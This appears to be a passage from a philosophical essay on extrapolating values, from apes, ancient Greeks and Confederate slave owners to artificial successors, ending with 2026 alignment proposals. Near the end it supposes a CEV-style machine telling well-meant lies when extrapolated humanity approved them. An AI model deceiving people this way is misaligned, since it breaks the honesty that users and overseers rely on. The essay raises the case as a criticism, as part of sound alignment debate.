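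Some steps from ape to human could pass this test. Suppose a mother feeds and guards every infant she has, and half of them die anyway. She is already failing by her own standards, as the Aristotelians were with the cannonball. If she learns about infection, she can save more of them and see that she went wrong because germs are invisible. Her aim hasn't changed. A mother who boils her water could not, in the same way, realise that germs were never the problem. The same goes for an ape that attacks harmless strangers because it wrongly expects them to attack first. So an extrapolated ape that approves of medicine, or regrets some ancient fights, is correcting its ancestors by their own standards.

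Caring about strangers as much as about kin is a much harder case. Taylor discusses a similar moral change. In the mid-eighteenth century, a crowd in Paris watched executioners torture a man to death for trying to kill the king of France. Taylor thinks those people cared about suffering but believed that a terrible crime had upset the order of the world and that only a terrible punishment could restore it. When people stopped believing in that order, the concern about suffering they had always had could count for more.

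Pre-human apes may also have minded a stranger's distress a little. But as far as we know, no false theory of the universe suppressed that concern. They cared more about their own young, and teaching them cosmology wouldn't change that, so the impartial ape's extra concern for strangers doesn't seem to correct an error. A change in either direction could also be plausibly described as a correction. An ape that became impartial could say that it used to overlook other apes' pain. If it later became partial again, it could say that it had been mistaken to treat strangers as if they were its children.

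A taste for epic poetry neither passes nor fails this test, because the ape had no earlier view of poetry to correct and no problem that the *Iliad* solved. The same is true of language, although language would let the ape notice many of its mistakes.

The test is still partly circular. Taylor admits that the old view's errors may become visible only from the new position, and an ape whose team had trained it to enjoy public executions might well call its former squeamishness a confusion. It helps to require that the earlier creature was already in some kind of trouble, as the mother was when her infants died. Critics of MacIntyre say that his method relies on the standards of his own tradition, but *In defense of the rationality of traditions* (Seipel, 2015) argues that they are mistaken. Taylor thinks that some human cultures may be too far apart for arguments of this kind, and he says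 we have almost no understanding of what human sacrifice meant to the Aztecs. Apes are much further from us than the Aztecs were, so these arguments may not work for them either.

### Where approval comes from

The circularity worry can easily rule out too much. Howard points out that all our values have causes, including our upbringing, our bodies and the people we happened to meet. If, as Street argues, natural selection shaped what humans care about, it also shaped what apes cared about. So if we discounted approval whenever we could say what produced it, we would have to discount the ape's original wants as well as its later ones, and would have nothing left to extrapolate.

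A narrower rule would forbid people from justifying a choice by citing a fact that depends on their making it. This excludes the justification given for the girl who wants a baby, since she won't prefer to have conceived unless she conceives. But Harman doubts that the rule identifies the real mistake. Suppose someone ought to do something but would come to hate having done it, and if she refrained, would become attached to how things turned out. She would then prefer to have refrained whatever she did. Her preference wouldn't depend on her choice, but it would still be a bad reason to refrain. Harman leaves open whether such cases exist. If they do, they are also a problem for Howard's rule, under which this person should refrain.

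We can dismiss approval only if it has some defect besides having been produced by the change, and the most plausible one is that it doesn't depend on what is being approved. The young mother would have loved whichever child she had. The clown might have blessed his father for almost any injury that left him with only one career. We can test the extrapolated ape for this defect by keeping the procedure the same but showing it a false history, in which its descendants kept one another in cages and let their infants starve. If it approves of that history as warmly as the real one, its approval shouldn't count, whatever produced it.

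An ape given a fully human mind would probably pass this test, because humans can tell a good history from a dreadful one. It would do worse on the earlier test, which changes the starting values, because a squirrel given the same mind would reach the same verdict. That verdict may be about as good a judgement of human history as a thoughtful human's, but unless moral realism explains why the ape and the squirrel agree, it isn't evidence of what apes would have endorsed.

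The two checks can give different results for different parts of one ape's verdict. Suppose the ape approves of vaccines because they keep infants alive. It would change its mind if it learned that vaccines killed infants, and a creature that had never cared about its young might not approve of them. Suppose the ape also loves the *Iliad* after ten years of lessons. It may now be a good judge of poetry and unable to stand bad epics, but a squirrel given the same lessons would presumably love the *Iliad* too.

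## The same question about earlier and later humans

Extrapolating a human's values requires adding far less than extrapolating an ape's, because a human already has language, the idea of a remote descendant, and opinions about what sort of person to be. An ancient Greek, for example, would not have to be taught to love the *Iliad*. If the question about outcomes is hard only because pre-human apes are so far from us, it should be easier when the ancestor is human.

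### The Greeks look at the answer

Yudkowsky asks what the ancient Greeks could have done to avoid ruining the future, by our standards, if they had invented superintelligence. According to Arbital, programming in their own values would have been a mistake, because they would have included glorious death in battle. Suppose they build CEV instead, but look at its output before switching it on. They see a future with no glorious deaths in battle and are horrified.

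The Greeks' horror shows that the output differs from what they want now, and that they understand it well enough to mind. An ape couldn't understand it that well, since the most distant wishes on Yudkowsky's scale are incomprehensible rather than outrageous. But the horror doesn't show whether the mechanism works. The Greeks looking at the output haven't learned what their extrapolated selves learned, so they might be horrified even if it worked. And if it had simply replaced the Greeks' minds with modern ones, it would have produced the same peaceful future and the same horror. To find out, the Greeks would have to follow the steps from their own values to the result and see whether they accept each one.

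Greeks who look at the result may be tempted to override it if they dislike it, but if they refuse on principle to look, they may miss a flaw that turns their world into paperclips. To keep the others from adjusting the result to their taste, Arbital suggests letting one person look and answer only "proceed" or "stop", perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop". But that person is still a Greek, and might well answer "stop" because the result lacks something Greeks value, such as glorious deaths.

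It is easy for us to side with the extrapolated Greeks because they agree with us. Their descendants did stop admiring death in battle, but that doesn't show that the Greeks themselves would have done so on reflection. Arbital rejects the idea of asking what a civilisation would think a thousand years later, partly because people might by then have accidentally put themselves in a state of bliss while altering their own brains. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* adds that a pill that changes what you think is right doesn't change what is right. If a pill would make you approve of murdering twelve-year-olds, your future approval is no reason to take it. The Greeks could reasonably ask whether their descendants' values changed because they learned something or in the way the pill would change them.

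Some of the change probably came from learning. *The Narrowing Circle* observes that modern ethics has dropped almost every supernatural being from moral concern, and objects that people who celebrate an expanding moral circle dismiss this by saying such beings don't exist. An ancient Greek would be appalled by our empty temples. But if Zeus doesn't exist, an extrapolated Greek would stop worrying about offending him, and we can predict that without assuming the Greek shares our tastes.

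Glory is a harder case, because no discovery about the world shows that a long life is better than a short and famous one. The Greeks had mixed feelings about it. In the *Odyssey*, the ghost of Achilles, who had chosen the short life, says he would rather be a poor man's hired hand than king of all the dead. A Greek who thought hard about that passage might come to care less about glory, or might decide that death had ruined Achilles's character.

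### What a slave owner would have wanted

Commenters on a forum had a similar argument about nineteenth-century slave owners in the American South. One thought that the owners, acting on their extrapolated values, would obviously have treated black and white people more or less equally. Another asked what would happen if an owner valued white superiority for its own sake. The reply was that extrapolated owners could remain racist only if the facts justified racism, or if their deepest standards of reasoning were radically unlike ours, for instance because they gave no weight to empathy or consistency. A more cautious commenter, who said that extrapolation is only as good as its inputs, expected the owners' extrapolated values to forbid slavery because the historical arguments for it were poor, but wouldn't have been hugely surprised by the opposite result.

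The reply leaves out the possibility of an owner who knows all the facts, reasons consistently and feels some empathy for everyone, but cares much more about his own family and people like them, as the informed ape does. His standards of reasoning would not be strange. According to the reply, society's quick rejection of the ideas behind slavery would be puzzling if nothing could have changed an owner's mind. But it took a war to end slavery in the South, and an owner's grandchildren can grow up with different values even if nobody persuaded him.

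In his *Corner Stone Speech* of March 1861, as a newspaper reporter recorded it, Alexander Stephens, the vice president of the Confederacy, granted that if the races were equal, the abolitionists' conclusions "would be logical and just". He thought science had shown that the races were unequal, and he compared this supposed discovery to Harvey's discovery of the circulation of the blood. He was wrong about the science, so if we take him at his word, better information would have been enough to make him an abolitionist.

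We probably shouldn't take Stephens entirely at his word. He also appealed to the Bible, and the Southern economy depended on slavery, so he might have found another premise if this one had been refuted. Better self-knowledge could have helped. An example on Arbital describes someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, until they see a printout of their emotions and find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them. Stephens might likewise have found that he believed in inequality because it was convenient.

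Stephens also said that Jefferson and most of the leading statesmen of his time had thought slavery wrong in principle and expected it to pass away. If so, the South's leaders had since moved further from the view they would have held with better information, and a historian would be wrong to treat the later view as the more reflective one.

Ignorance explains much less about John Newton, the slave-ship captain who later wrote "Amazing Grace". University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that he was deeply religious but had no scruples about the slave trade, and looked back on it in horror only after abolitionists had begun to seriously challenge it. As a captain, he almost certainly knew the main facts. Perhaps the abolitionists made him think about suffering he had managed to ignore, or perhaps they changed what respectable people could say, and he went along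 with it. An extrapolation should include the first kind of influence and leave out the second, but the two are hard to tell apart from the outside.

People can also learn about a moral principle by living under it. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) describes how Haiti, Jamaica, the United States and other societies experimented with free labour after slavery, and how freed people's disputes over its terms shaped how others understood freedom. An owner who sincerely believed that plantations couldn't run without slaves might have learned from such an experiment. But he couldn't have worked out the result just by thinking harder, so anyone extrapolating his views has to predict how a whole society would have turned out.

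Others doubt that learning or reflection explains much of this moral change. *Value evolution* argues that people adopted each supposed moral advance when it became profitable for those in power. It says that the northern states had little use for slaves because their short growing season made it cheaper to hire workers when needed. Commenters replied that factories can use labour all year, and that most of the tropical colonies in the New World abolished slavery well before the United States did.

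The historian Christopher Leslie Brown has a less mechanical explanation. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he traces the British campaign against the slave trade, which began in the late 1780s, to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath. Notes on his interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast add that people questioned slavery in many civilisations but only one lasting, successful movement against it ever arose, which suggests that abolition wasn't inevitable. *Moral Teleology* argues instead that certain mechanisms consistently push societies towards moral improvement. But even if abolition was a matter of luck, slave owners might still have rejected slavery on reflection, and most societies may never have given them occasion to reflect.

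Commenters on *Value evolution* also imagined people travelling through time. One thought that a modern visitor to Rome would be horrified by the slaves and gladiators, while a Roman visiting us would only be surprised that we manage without them, because people in the past accepted many cruelties as the only way to avoid something worse. Another imagined a visitor from the past who is disgusted by interracial marriage and by women in authority, and suggested asking one's own racist grandmother. These are guesses, but the first is useful because it separates practices people think are necessary from those they admire. People who defend a practice as a necessary evil should give it up once they learn it isn't necessary, but they may not give up something they admire, such as a glorious death.

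Anyone who predicts that an extrapolated slave owner would agree with modern people should also ask how they reached that prediction. In Yudkowsky's *Archimedes's Chronophone* (2007), you can talk to Archimedes through a device that transmits ways of thinking instead of words. If you argue carefully for equality, having chosen that conclusion in advance, he hears a careful argument for the privileges of wealthy male landowners, because the same way of thinking would lead him to defend the accepted opinion of his own era. Yudkowsky argues that the first people to turn against slavery can't have done so by looking for arguments against it. If we keep adjusting an extrapolation procedure until the slave owner becomes an abolitionist, we are also arguing for a conclusion we chose in advance.

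The human cases are therefore easier than the ape's when a practice depends on a false belief, and Stephens stated the belief his depended on. When someone knows the facts but cares more about his own side, predicting what he would endorse if he were more intelligent is nearly as hard as predicting it for the ape.

### Nobody chose what farming led to

Whether or not earlier people would have endorsed what came after them, Ben Garfinkel argues that nobody chose it. Ten thousand years ago, no one decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that complex states, widespread slavery, more disease and stricter hierarchies would follow. He thinks no generation really gets to choose the future as long as there is strong competition or a lot of random drift, though a few groups, such as the early Christians, have had a lasting influence.

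One commenter suspected that values had changed less than this suggests, and said that human values 150,000 years ago don't seem all that different from ours. Garfinkel doesn't think people took up farming because their values had changed, such as by becoming keener on slavery or more willing to risk disease. He thinks technology and the economy changed, and values largely followed. He guesses that without those technological and economic changes, the difference between the average societies of 10,000 BC and 1000 AD would have been less than half as large.

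Another commenter offered vegetarianism as a counterexample, because it has been much more common in India than in southern China for centuries, even though the climate and crops are fairly similar. Garfinkel agreed that such cultural differences can matter and last a long time, but he thinks technology matters more over long enough periods.

This dispute affects how we should interpret a hunter-gatherer's verdict on her descendants. If technology caused most of the change in how people lived, she could share nearly all her descendants' values and still deplore how they lived, and many of them might agree with her. A slave in an early farming state, for example, could hate being a slave without having hunter-gatherer values. If values also changed a great deal, her descendants might be content with things she would hate, and their contentment might just be a result of that change in values.

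### Descendants who want descendants

In *On Evolved Values*, the economist Robin Hanson predicts what any distant descendants of present-day humans will care about. Selection favours creatures that behave as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted more descendants than their rivals. Humans do this through a mess of poorly understood habits and desires that worked in the environments where they evolved. Hanson thinks a creature will do better in new and varied environments if it knows that it wants descendants and works out how to get them. So he expects that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will "directly and abstractly know that they simply value more descendants".

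Hanson thinks this will be true whether they are biological or artificial, and under any government that leaves room for selection. If a world government controlled who could reproduce, for example, selection would favour those best at winning its approval. The prediction depends on explicit calculation beating instincts such as parental love, which may not happen everywhere. He also allows that maximising reproduction may happen to serve other values in some stable arrangements, though he thinks these may be hard to maintain.

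Most people today probably wouldn't endorse descendants like these. The aim isn't completely alien, since many people want grandchildren. But these descendants would value music and friendship only as far as they helped with reproduction, and they would value each child for adding to the total. People can see what is missing from that without being made more intelligent. More reflection probably wouldn't change most people's minds either, since understanding why parental love evolved doesn't weaken it.

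Hanson has an argument that might appeal to them. If you build a useful bridge and have fewer descendants as a result, you help civilisation but make bridge-builders rarer in the future. So someone who wants bridges in the distant future has a reason to care about reproduction now. But that person wants descendants so that there will be bridges, while the descendants Hanson describes would build bridges in order to reproduce.

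Hanson thinks we could avoid this only by stopping evolution or slowing it drastically. That would take a strong government over the whole of civilisation, and he thinks the result might slowly rot, so he doesn't consider it worthwhile. This is an argument for tolerating these descendants. Hanson says he has long been used to the idea that our distant descendants will be weird, but he could be used to that idea without endorsing it.

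### Artificial successors

The newcomer who asked about apes was really asking about AI, so we should also ask whether people could accept AI systems as their descendants. One reason to accept them is that people love adopted children as their own, so shared genes don't seem essential. AI systems also inherit a good deal from us, because developers train them on what people have written and photographed. *Position* notes that the systems pick up human prejudices in the process. Hanson, in a passage that Garfinkel quotes, sees no reason for people who worry about changing values to focus on AI. He thinks human culture can already produce a very wide range of values, and he expects AI systems in the shorter run to take on social roles near humans or roles that humans once had.

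Garfinkel replies that human biology at least strongly biases people towards certain values, and that an AI system needn't share those biases. An adopted child is born with them. Pre-human apes passed on their attachments without having to list them, but people who build an AI system have to find a way to give it the right concerns, and training it on human writing may not be enough.

Another difference is that pre-human apes were long dead by the time their descendants cleared forests and built cities, while people alive now might have to live alongside their artificial successors. They would then be in the position of both the ancestral apes and today's chimpanzees.

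Accepting AI systems as our descendants wouldn't settle whether to endorse what they did. Like the ape, we could have good reason to want capable successors and still hate the result, but we can still try to make that outcome less likely, which the ape cannot.

Garfinkel thinks the results of AI could be much worse by our standards than the results of farming were by hunter-gatherers' standards. He doesn't describe this as humanity losing control of its future, because he thinks humanity never had much. He suggests clearer worries: individuals might have unusually little influence over their own lives, future people might be unusually dissatisfied, or humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and choose its future. He adds that all of these could happen even if AI systems did roughly what their users intended.

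Another forum writer worries about AI systems that want whatever people want when technology makes it easy to change what people want. People at each stage might approve of the next change after careful thought, yet the changes could eventually produce values that we would completely reject even once we understood them. Similarly, each stage between our ape ancestors and us could have approved of the next, even if the first apes would have rejected our values.

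Two papers from 2026 don't rely entirely on what extrapolated people would ultimately want. *Position* objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because its only standard is what extrapolated humanity would want. If extrapolated humanity approved of some well-meant lies, a CEV machine would tell those lies. The paper instead proposes that AI systems aim for competence within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that even extrapolated wishes couldn't override. It leaves people free to disagree about anything that respects those limits.

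If the Confederacy had built a machine like this, the accuracy requirement would have ruled out Stephens's main premise. The limits are less effective against a cruel practice that doesn't depend on a false belief. *Position* expects them to stop AI systems from endorsing caste segregation, but it uses "lawfulness" to mean that officials apply rules predictably and impersonally, and officials can apply unjust rules that way. The limits would also have left the Greeks free to admire glorious deaths, because there is no external benchmark for whether a long life is better.

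In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to actively support human flourishing, without assuming that flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. They want individuals and communities to choose their own goals and keep revising them. With such systems, the Greeks could have gone on admiring glorious deaths until they or their grandchildren changed their minds. Nobody would have had to approve of our world in advance, but the Greeks would have had no assurance that they would like where the changes led. Laukkonen and colleagues do think that an AI system's values need some stability, mainly so that hostile users can't turn it to harmful ends, and they acknowledge that this conflicts with the need for constant revision.
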